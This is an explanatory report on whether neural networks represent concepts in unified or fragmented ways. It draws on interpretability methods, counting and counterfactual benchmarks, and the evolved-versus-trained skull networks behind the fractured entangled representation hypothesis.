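# Fragmented and unified concept representations in neural networks

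## What it means for a concept to have one internal representation or many

A neural network may need the same concept in many settings. A language model, for instance, needs the number three when it reads a recipe, a proof or a football report. The network may represent the concept once, in a single internal mechanism used in every setting, or several times, in separate mechanisms used in different settings. Most of the evidence on which of these happens comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

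Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give the example of a model that can count both bricks and apples. It might use one counting mechanism for both, or two mechanisms that do the same work but share no parts, one for text about bricks and the other for text about apples. Either version could get full marks on a counting test. But if the model learned a better way of counting from bricks, its counting of apples would improve immediately with a shared mechanism and not at all with separate ones. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training tends to produce models with separate mechanisms, whose representations they call "fractured".

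Here, a *concept* is something in the world or in a task that a network may need in several *contexts*, meaning settings such as languages, topics or kinds of object. A concept's representation is *unified* if the network uses the same internal variable or mechanism for it in every context, and *fragmented* if the network uses separate ones in different contexts.

### What is inside a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, holds a vector of activations for every token, often several thousand numbers long. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, attention heads and MLP blocks read from this vector and add their results back to it. Attention heads bring in information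 from other tokens, while MLP blocks work on one token at a time.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network itself encodes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of features that much later work builds on. In this model, each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature: x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is a strength and each W is a direction. We could then test whether a text lists three objects by measuring how far the vector points along a "three" direction.

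A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a network usually has use for more features than that. It can store the extra ones by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*, but the overlap makes features interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. "Bricks present" adds one and "apples present" subtracts one, so a positive value means bricks and a negative value means apples. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, the scheme fails only on the one text in ten thousand that has both, because the two cancel and the network detects neither.

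Researchers don't know these directions in advance, so they estimate them. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a *latent*, with its own direction and activation. A latent is a hypothesis about a feature, and it can be wrong. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but that still scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

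A *circuit* describes how a network gets from the features it holds at some point to an answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sparse subset of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on one task, and notes that the result depends on the search method. Most such methods build on *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on three apples, runs it again on five, and then repeats the first run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the second. If the answer moves from three towards five, that component carries information about the number. *Counting Circuits* (2026) applied this to 100 pairs of pictures of black dots, where each pair had similar layouts but different numbers of dots. The image positions carried the count in the earlier layers. From layer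 15 onward, their importance dropped sharply and the last token of the prompt took over, peaking in importance at layer 23.

### Four levels at which to ask

Whether a network has one representation of counting or several depends on the level of description. At the level of directions, the representation is unified if "three" has the same direction in a text about bricks as in a text about apples. At the level of the dictionary, it is unified if one latent responds to any three objects, and split if one latent responds to three bricks and another to three apples. However, a dictionary is the researchers' description of the network, so a split there may exist only in the description. Larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. At the level of mechanisms, counting is unified if the same heads and MLP blocks do it in both texts,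 and at the level of weights, if the weights encode the counting procedure only once. Kumar and colleagues care most about the weights, and they compare them with DNA, which encodes one side of a symmetric body mostly once and reuses it for the other. All four levels concern a single model, so they don't address whether different models converge on similar representations.

Mechanisms are distinct from weights because the same weights can do different jobs. An attention head receives different inputs in different tasks, and *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates two ways its job can then change. The head can respond to different facts, or its output can affect later components differently.

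A concept can be unified at one level and fragmented at another. Suppose a network has learned two sets of attention heads, one that counts bricks and one that counts apples, and both write their result along the same "three" direction, which later layers use to produce the word. Counting is then unified in directions but fragmented in mechanisms and weights. A researcher who compared only the directions would correctly report a single concept of number but miss the two separate counting mechanisms.

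Two tasks can use the same component but different features inside it, so a map of components shows one mechanism where a map of features shows two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons. Circuits at the level of single neurons were much more task-specific.

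Counting is a case where it is hard to tell whether a model has one representation of a concept or many. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) gave open models lists such as "apple, apple, apple" and asked for the total. They averaged the activations at each list position over many kinds of fruit, then subtracted the average for one position from the average for another, such as position three from position six. Adding this difference to the third item of a list moved the model's answer towards the one it would have given if that item had come sixth. Difference vectors from fruit also worked on lists of animals. The model gave the intended number 68 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 54 per cent for shifts of one to 81 per cent for shifts of four. This suggests that fruit and animals largely share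 the direction along which a count grows.

When a list held two apples, then three oranges, then four peaches, the activations at the end of each block encoded 2, 3 and 4, whereas a single running total would have been 2, 5 and 9. Separate totals need not mean fragmentation, because the model could use one method to compute them all, as a shopkeeper does when counting apples and then peaches. The experiment shows that the values are separate, but not whether separate attention heads compute them.

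### Distributed codes, spare copies and side effects

A network can represent a count across a thousand neurons and still have a single variable for it. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features, each on its own neuron. Rotating the pair of directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but this changes only the coordinate system. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers everything. A "three" direction that runs across a thousand neurons is unified if the network uses it for both bricks and apples.

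Redundancy is harder to tell apart from fragmentation. An engineer may fit a machine with two identical counters so that one can take over when the other fails. Each handles bricks and apples alike, so the machine has a spare copy of a general mechanism and no division by context. Networks seem to have something similar without anyone's having designed it: *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several almost non-overlapping circuits in one model, each able to do the same task alone. (Kumar and colleagues call fractured mechanisms redundant as well, since one would have been enough, but each of theirs runs only in its own context.)

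Circuits for different inputs can have different connections without those connections being specialized for those inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C and must produce D, using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits from different bands had different connections, but the connections found in only one band also helped on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. They call this apparent division "phantom specialization". Their procedure can detect a real division, since it did so in small transformers that they had trained to follow one rule under one cue and another rule under another.

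The brick and apple circuits count as separate representations only if the brick circuit fails on apples. A difference in wiring is not enough. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found some in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The most common result, in 86 pairs, was that only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant.

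Entanglement is the extent to which changing one concept also disturbs others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. Entanglement can vary independently of fragmentation, which concerns how many mechanisms serve one concept.

| | Factored: a change stays within its concept | Entangled: a change spills into other concepts |
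|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | One counter serves bricks and apples. Adjusting it alters the number and nothing else. | One counter serves both. Adjusting it also alters, say, the colour the model gives the objects. |
| **Fragmented** | Bricks and apples have separate counters. Adjusting one alters that count and nothing else. | Bricks and apples have separate counters. Adjusting the one for bricks also alters their colour. |

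Kumar and colleagues contrast "unified factored" representations with "fractured entangled" ones, and expect fracture and entanglement to occur together. That is an empirical claim, and evidence of entanglement is not by itself evidence of fragmentation. The framework of Eastwood and Williams, which *DCI-ES* (2022) extends, includes an older, similar pair of measures. Disentanglement is high when each variable of a code captures one underlying factor, and completeness is high when each factor needs only one variable. Completeness differs slightly from unity as used here, because it is lower when a factor occupies many variables, even if every context uses them all in the same way.

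### The criterion of correct change

From here on, this report calls a representation unified to the extent that changing it in one context correctly changes behaviour in the others. For example, a researcher might study a model only as it counts bricks, and find a change, such as an added vector or an edit to the weights, that turns its answer from "three" into "four". The researcher then makes the same change while the model counts apples. If that answer also becomes "four", the two contexts share whatever the change affected.

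"To the extent" allows for partial sharing, which may well be the usual case. The transfer from fruit to animals is one example. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes another in the attention heads that make models tend to reuse material from their prompt. A common core works across families of relations, and each family modulates it. Deciding what counts as "correctly" takes some judgement. It may be appropriate to use different methods for counting seven apples and estimating the size of a crowd, and a network that does so is not fragmented for that reason.

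Whether a swap of activations can show that two tasks share a representation depends heavily on where in the network it is made. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found a set of directions late in each of six open-weight models that carries whatever number the model is about to write. The number appears there at nearly the same depth whether the model has counted it, copied it or looked it up. Swapping activations at that point from a prompt about four bricks into one about apples could therefore make the model write "four" even if it had wholly separate counters for bricks and apples. A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the change may have been too small or another copy of the representation may have compensated for it.

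Correlated activations do not meet the criterion. Hasani and colleagues found that activations for an item in a given position, such as the third, are similar across lists of different things. But two lists of three items also have the same length and the same number of commas, and the similarity could come from those. A model may also not use information that can be read from its activations. Dai and Fan trained probes, simple readouts that recover a named property from activations, and could read the count at the final token at every depth they tried. When they changed the activations along that direction, the answer stayed the same at essentially every site in all six models, so the direction held real information that the models were not using there. Shifting the count at all the item positions, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for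 each item of shift.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about images. Probes could read the number of black stones on a board from the image encoder, but tying that information to the answer took a further experiment that masked the stones' patches. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-step scale, with readability near the bottom and an intervention that changes behaviour near the top. A weak correlation can also mislead, by hiding information that is present. In Shi and colleagues' example of two features stored in one number, no linear probe can explain more than half the variance of either feature, but a slightly more flexible readout recovers both almost perfectly.

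### Whether every concept has a feature

Asking whether a network has one representation of a concept or several assumes that it has representations that can be counted. The weak form of this assumption, the weak feature hypothesis, is that networks encode many of the properties they use as directions in activation space, and there is plenty of evidence for it. The strong feature hypothesis is that networks encode practically everything this way, and that each direction has a meaning a person could recognise on its own. If the strong hypothesis were true, a sufficiently long list of features would show whether a network has one representation of counting or many.

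Sceptics argue that a network may handle a concept without any discrete feature for it. Consider a model that must judge whether a list has more bricks than apples. One attention head could spread its attention evenly over the list, adding a small amount for each brick and subtracting the same amount for each apple. The sum is positive only when there are more bricks. The model never represents the number of bricks or the number of apples, though an observer would naturally describe it as counting both and comparing them. It therefore has no feature for "three" that could be unified or fragmented.

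A defender of the strong form of the hypothesis can reply that the feature in this case is "more bricks than apples". Elhage and colleagues leave room for this reply. They consider three working definitions of a feature, lean towards one without committing to it, and note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. But the reply protects the hypothesis by removing most of its content, because some direction can nearly always be made to fit a behaviour after the fact.

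The criterion of correct change applies whether the concept is a feature or a procedure. Researchers can alter the head so that the model reverses its answer about bricks and apples, then check whether its answer about nails and pears also reverses. For a concept of this kind, the directions and the dictionary don't give separate counts to compare, so researchers have to examine the mechanisms and weights to determine whether it has one representation or many.

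## What inconsistent answers reveal about internal representation

Researchers need access to a model's activations or weights to apply the criterion of correct change, and those outside a company rarely have this access for its commercial models. Much of the case for fragmentation is therefore based on behavioural evidence that a model handles a concept correctly in one context and incorrectly in another. From this evidence, researchers can only indirectly infer something about one of the four levels, usually mechanisms.

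Kumar and colleagues begin by telling GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that they have 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asking how many things they have. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong in all three trials, and the answer they quote is 10. They conclude that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two sums.

Their other examples date from spring 2025. GPT-4o correctly replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list of seven in all three attempts, but it failed every time to do the same with the words of a seven-word sentence. OpenAI's image generator succeeded every time at drawing a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but when asked for an ape with an extra thumb, it produced three pictures, each wrong in a different way.

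### From a wrong answer to a second mechanism

The argument behind these examples runs as follows. A model that succeeds in context A has some mechanism that works there. Context B calls for the same concept and differs from A only in ways that shouldn't matter. If the mechanism from A also served B, the model would succeed in B. It fails, so something else must be at work in B. (The reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot get from B back to A, invites the same argument.)

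A failure in B does not establish fragmentation, which means that several mechanisms serve one concept. A shared mechanism can also fail in B, for instance because it receives bad input there or because later layers override its output. The model may also have no mechanism for B at all.

It is also hard to find two contexts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. The sentence in the word task was "I am coming for tomorrow that way", so GPT-4o had to replace "I" and keep "am", but hardly any other English word can come before "am" there. In two of its three replies, such as "You are leaving for today that evening", it replaced all four of the right words, and its only mistake was to change "am" to agree with the new subject. It could evidently find positions in a list of words. Kumar and colleagues notice the interference from grammar and take it as a hint of entanglement, which seems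 fair, but the example is weak evidence of two separate mechanisms for finding positions.

The ape pictures have a similar problem. In two of the three, the ape was also missing fingers, so the generator may have been bad at drawing apes' hands. Asking it for an ordinary ape's hand would have helped test this.

### Larger tests of the same kind

Three trials of one prompt are weak evidence about animals in general. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, ran 500 trials per condition on GPT-4. They gave it lists that randomly mixed two words and asked how many times one of them appeared. In lists of 20, it counted "mango" correctly 48.2 per cent of the time and "airedale" only 29.6 per cent. In lists of ten there was no reliable difference. Counting accuracy therefore depended on the thing counted, at least for these words and at some list lengths.

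However, accuracy depended even more on the phrasing. Putting the list before the question raised the score for mangoes in lists of 20 from 48.2 to 76.2 per cent. This seems a good reason to distrust inferring separate counters from either gap. If the gap between mangoes and airedales showed that GPT-4 had two counters, this larger gap would show that it had separate counters for questions before and after a list.

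A more systematic approach is to change the rules of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks, calling the altered versions counterfactual. For example, they asked for two-digit sums in base 9 and for judgements about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also checked that the models had understood the new rules. For arithmetic, they did this by asking which number comes next. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly beat chance under the new rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

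All four models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how often each base appears in text, and conclude that the models relied partly on procedures tied to familiar conditions. But they also found that scores under the old and new rules tended to rise and fall together, which they interpret as a sign of some transferable reasoning. This correlation is weak evidence either way, because longer sums would be harder under both sets of rules even if the models used a separate mechanism for each.

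The gap between bases persists in newer models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models arithmetic problems with numbers of up to ten digits, allowing 32 attempts at each. The models solved every base 10 addition within 32 attempts, but on average they failed all 32 attempts on 40 per cent of the base 7 multiplications. A single attempt can also be misleading. On three-digit additions in base 7, the smallest model solved 8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt but 98 per cent within 32 attempts. It seems to have had a procedure for base 7 that worked only some of the time.

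Changing the numbers in a problem is a milder test. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants, which many readers took as evidence of memorised solutions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, allowing for differences in difficulty between questions, and found a significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and this difference explained half of the eight cases. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under each of four other prompt formats.

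Newer models differ widely on these variants. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 96.8 per cent, about what leading models score on the original benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7 per cent. Gemini 3 scored 26.4 per cent when set to think as little as possible and 78.2 per cent when set to think at length. If both settings run the same weights, the lower score cannot show that the model lacked the concepts it needed.

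### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) compared how models explain a concept with how they use it. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, and exams depend on this. The researchers use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages, for cases in which a model correctly answers questions that would prove understanding in a person but does not understand the concept. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology.

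The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when classifying examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

In a second test, which bears more directly on representation, Mancoridis and colleagues had a model write either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. The average score was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. They conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea.

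The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. The explanation and the judgement agree, and only the writing went wrong. A model with a single concept of rhyme would give the same three answers if it had some difficulty finding a word that fit both the sound and the sense.

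Similar mismatches appear in models from late 2026. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models valid and flawed versions of mechanics problems. In one set of runs, Claude Opus 5 solved the valid version 18 times but accepted a flawed one 9 times. Here too, the second task requires something extra, because a model can calculate an answer without checking whether the problem makes sense.

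### Other explanations for the same failures

A model may have a single shared concept but fail to access it in some contexts. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) presented arithmetic in the digits of various scripts, with the rest of the prompt in English. A table matching each unfamiliar digit to the usual one improved accuracy the most. This result is more likely if the model has one way of doing arithmetic that works once it reads the digits correctly than if it has a separate one for each script.

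Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility about music. A model asked for a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a chance of error. They suggest that this extra step could itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. That may be right, but the tune would still be unified by the criterion of correct change, because altering the stored version would alter it in every key.

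Another common explanation is that tokenisation splits words into pieces, so a model may lose track of where items begin and end. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested this by asking seven open models to count the items in lists. Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took up to about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the simple explanation that more tokens per item make counting harder, but it doesn't rule out tokenisation as a cause, because the random strings were also easier to tell apart.

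Models also favour likely text over information in the prompt. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compared answers to the same questions about a database before and after its contents were changed. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall on questions that needed only a lookup, but it fell by 10.13 points on harder questions and 18.92 points on the hardest. The model could therefore read the altered entries, but it seems to have fallen back on prior knowledge as the reasoning grew longer.

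Finally, B may need a skill that A doesn't. GPT-4 did badly on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, and critics took this as evidence that it could not reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suspected that GPT-4 had trouble counting along the new alphabet to find each letter's position. When they let it run code, it used the code to do this counting and did about as well as people. The same caution applies to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), in which models solved all 80 programming problems in mainstream languages but at most 11.2 per cent in obscure ones. In the rarest languages, the models typically failed by writing programs that did not compile, and such failures are little evidence of whether a model had the right algorithm.

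None of this rules out fragmentation in any particular case. It does mean that someone has to look inside the model, and Ait Hou and colleagues did. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B was right about every list of ten items and only 5 per cent of lists of eleven, for which it often answered 12. Judging by behaviour alone, one might suppose that it had a good counter for even numbers and a bad one for odd numbers. But across the seven models, a single linear probe per model could recover the true length from the activations in 85 to 96 per cent of the cases where the model's answer was wrong. The count was present late in the network, and the error seems to have arisen on the way from there to the answer. (The probe shows that the count was readable, not that the model was using it.)

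Two models can also make the same mistake for different reasons. Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B both tend to turn odd lengths into even ones. Reversing and halving the output of one late MLP block corrected 20 per cent of the errors in Qwen, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma.

### Why correct answers don't show unity

GPT-4, released in 2023, no longer made GPT-3's mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues point out two possible explanations, either of which would lead the model to answer 9 every time. The model may have come to use one method of adding for everything, perhaps through grokking, a sudden shift during training from memorised answers to a general rule. Or it may have acquired enough separate methods to cover animals as well as pencils.

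A network can produce perfect output from disorganised parts, as some networks trained to draw a skull do. Models that add correctly can also rely partly on a collection of narrow heuristics. As a model improves, its mistakes provide less evidence of whether its internal representations are fragmented or unified.

Success in unfamiliar contexts is more informative, because separate mechanisms can cover only the contexts that training has prepared them for. *LastWords* (2026) tested Claude models on six invented systems of number names. It concludes that Claude Opus 4.8 is the first Claude model that seems to have understood the problem, and it defends some of the model's departures from the answer key as perfectly natural. This looks more like a general grasp of number names than a list of known cases. But the paper notes that Claude has presumably read text in many languages, including reference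 works on how number names are formed. The invented systems may therefore have been more familiar than they look, and the model's success could still come from separate mechanisms that together cover many cases.

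## Two networks that draw the same image in different ways

If two networks give the same output for every input, no behavioural test can distinguish them, however different they are inside. Kumar and colleagues studied two such networks, which draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved as people chose which pictures to breed. The other learned the picture by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. The skull is nearly symmetric, so a network could use one representation of half a skull for both sides, or a separate one for each side. The evidence concerns individual neurons and weights.

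### Networks whose every response is visible

Both networks are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which draw a picture one pixel at a time. For each pixel, a CPPN receives the horizontal position x and vertical position y, each between −1 and 1, along with the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant. It returns three numbers that set the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

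Each neuron inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so its responses form a picture. At a resolution of 256 by 256, this picture shows the neuron's response to all 65,536 possible inputs. This can't be done for a language model, because nobody can list every text it might receive.

The neurons apply various functions to their inputs, including sine waves and bell curves. A network could use a bell curve to encode symmetry just once. The curve has the same value at x = −0.3 as at x = 0.3, so a neuron that computes it responds identically on the left and the right. If later neurons get their horizontal information only from that neuron, whatever they draw on the left also appears on the right, and a single set of weights defines both eyes. Mixing in a little of the raw x lets the two sides differ slightly, as they do in the skull. But a network could also produce the same picture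 by drawing the left eye with one group of neurons and the right eye with another.

### How people bred the skull

The original skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, each drawn by its own CPPN, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) combined the chosen networks and mutated them to make the next 15. Most mutations changed weights, but some added a neuron or a connection, so the initially small networks grew. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further. By Stanley's count, more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 pictures in seven years.

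Picbreeder had no target. A visitor who was breeding pictures of eggs and saw one that looked like a teapot could start breeding teapots instead. Users found thousands of recognisable or striking pictures this way, even though most possible CPPNs draw shapeless blobs.

### Training a second network on the same picture

NEAT produces irregular wiring, with connections that skip several layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave this wiring random weights and trained it to draw the skull, all three attempts got stuck. So they converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one, in which each layer receives input only from the layer before. They sorted the neurons into layers by the order in which the network computes them, and added neurons that pass a value along wherever a connection skipped layers. The converted network performs the same calculation as the evolved one.

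They then gave the layered architecture random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at every pixel. The resulting picture looks identical to the original. The evolved weights also fit this architecture, so an orderly solution was available, but gradient descent found a different one.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 neurons show a pattern not already present in an earlier layer. The trained network has an irregular patchwork of patterns in all 12 underlying layers, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

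The trained network also has many more distinct patterns, but I put less weight on this than on the missing symmetry, because the conversion filled the evolved network with neurons that only copy earlier patterns, while random starting weights make nearly every neuron in the trained network compute something different.

### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues then varied a single weight through a range of values, leaving the others fixed, and redrew the picture at each value. This *weight sweep* is close to a test of the weights by the criterion of correct change. If a weight is used to draw both sides of the skull, changing it should change both sides in the same way.

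In the evolved network, varying a single weight usually changes one feature of the skull. One weight, for instance, controls the height of the mouth and leaves the rest of the skull recognisable. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry smoothly and leaves most of the face alone. In the trained network, varying a single weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry.

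Two more pairs of networks gave similar results. The trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately, while the evolved one keeps them symmetric as its weights change. The evolved apple network has separate parts for the background, the body and the stem, and one of its weights swings the stem without changing anything else. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem, and the colour of the stem shifts with the background.

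The apple mainly shows entanglement, since its stem and body are different things that should vary separately. The skull and the butterfly are better evidence of fragmentation because each has one pattern that a network could have used twice.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

From these comparisons, Kumar and colleagues propose the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* that conventional gradient descent tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled, like those of the trained skull. The ideal opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which the evolved skull comes close to. They call the trained skull an "imposter" because its output doesn't show how disordered its internal representation is.

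They contrast this hypothesis with "representational optimism", the assumption that a network that performs better must have better internal representations. The two skull networks are a counterexample, because they perform equally well but only one has a fractured representation. An optimist can still reply that fracture disappears with enough data or doesn't matter in practice.

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to cause three problems. A network that has missed a regularity will generalise poorly to cases that depend on it. It will also be less creative, because small changes to a fractured network mostly produce broken faces, whereas small changes to a network that encodes symmetry once can produce new ones. Continual learning will be harder too, because learning something new disrupts regularities that the network only seemed to have captured. They expect these problems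 to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce.

In their view, a good representation also needs to be more than short. The most compact description of a single skull might have no separate control for the jaw or the eyelid, and someone would need those controls to draw a different skull.

The sweeps are only indirect evidence of these drawbacks. They show what happens when one weight changes alone, but further training changes all the weights together, and some of those changes could compensate for others. A direct test would train both skull networks on a second picture and compare how quickly they learned it and how much of the first picture they forgot. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites forthcoming work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley as evidence that Picbreeder networks lend themselves to continual learning. Lehman and Stanley also helped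 propose the original hypothesis.

### Why the two networks might differ

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the order in which each network acquired its regularities. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth came next. Later mutations acted on a network that already drew both sides with the same weights, so the skull inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent trained the other network directly on the finished picture, and that network learned the two sides separately.

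They suggest that something similar happens in language models. A model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires arithmetic, but the model hasn't yet learned general arithmetic, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. Putting the data in a better order might help, but they doubt that anyone could work out the right order by hand for everything a model learns.

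Picbreeder reached a good order without anyone planning it, which Kumar and colleagues credit to *open-ended search*, meaning search that collects interesting discoveries without a final goal. I think this leaves a large role for human taste. As they point out, people like symmetric pictures, so the visitors may have supplied a preference for symmetry that the trained network never received. If so, the skull is better evidence for search guided by someone who favours regularity than for open-ended search in general.

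NEAT itself is another possible cause, because it starts with small networks and adds to them gradually. The best evidence against this explanation predates the skull experiment. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, ran evolution with the fixed goal of reproducing pictures that Picbreeder users had found, with no people choosing along the way. They argue that the resulting failures "cannot be blamed on the evolutionary algorithm", which had earlier helped find the same pictures. According to Kumar and colleagues, the networks evolved towards a target in that study had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks.

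This suggests that aiming at a fixed target is a problem even without gradient descent. But a bloated network is not necessarily fractured, because its extra neurons could be spare copies or do nothing.

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on how Picbreeder worked. Deep networks can fit the same data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and once the predictions are good enough there is little pressure to replace it. On this account, a training method that strongly favoured simple solutions might also produce unified representations without open-ended search, at least in suitable domains.

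### Objections to the comparison

Pictures of single neurons wouldn't show whether the trained network is orderly along directions that run across many neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The patterns looked slightly more organised, but still far less organised than those of the evolved network.

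Principal components are only one of infinitely many choices of coordinates, so they also picked columns of weights at random and changed each column along a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network's image still changed in meaningful, symmetric ways, and the trained network's image was still distorted.

Geometry supports their reply. Adding symmetric patterns together always gives a symmetric pattern, so a layer that is wholly symmetric in one set of coordinates is symmetric in all of them. The asymmetric neurons in the trained network therefore can't be a symmetric layer seen in different coordinates.

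A rotation could still reveal symmetric directions, but they would not necessarily mean that the two sides share anything. Suppose one neuron draws the left eye and another draws the right. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives one direction that draws both eyes and another that draws one eye in positive and the other in negative. The first direction looks like a single feature for "eyes", even though two separate sets of weights still produce them. Changing the coordinates can change how many representations we count among the directions, but not how many times the weights encode an eye.

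Kumar and colleagues published a selection of the sweeps and judged them by eye. They say they tried to show both networks "in their best light" while keeping the examples representative of most sweeps, and they released the complete set. This is a reasonable response to concerns about cherry-picking, but a count of how many sweeps preserve the symmetry in each network would make it more convincing.

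Most networks use simpler functions than this mixture of sines and bell curves, so Kumar and colleagues trained layered networks that used only ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. The neurons in the ReLU skull network show skull shapes covered in erratic fine-grained patterns, which cancel out by the output. The butterfly and apple networks are disorderly too, so the unusual functions don't seem to cause the disorder. However, there is no evolved ReLU network for comparison, so we don't know how orderly one could be.

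The objection that each network learns only one picture is harder to dismiss. Training covers every pixel of the target, so a network that will only ever draw one skull does just as well by memorising each side separately as by treating the two sides as instances of the same thing. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), which evolves CPPNs under a reward for compositional structure, similarly warns that a flexible network fitted to a single patch of an image may memorise "idiosyncratic pixels".

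Kumar and colleagues reply that each pixel is a separate example, with its own correct output, and that the symmetry runs through all of them, so the picture stands for the entire behaviour of a larger model. That is fair, but a language model sees only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs during training and must generalise to the rest, which may put more pressure on it to reuse what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on two skulls, or eight, or trillions, might at some point switch to a unified representation, but it might also just become more fractured while making fewer errors. They leave testing this to future work.

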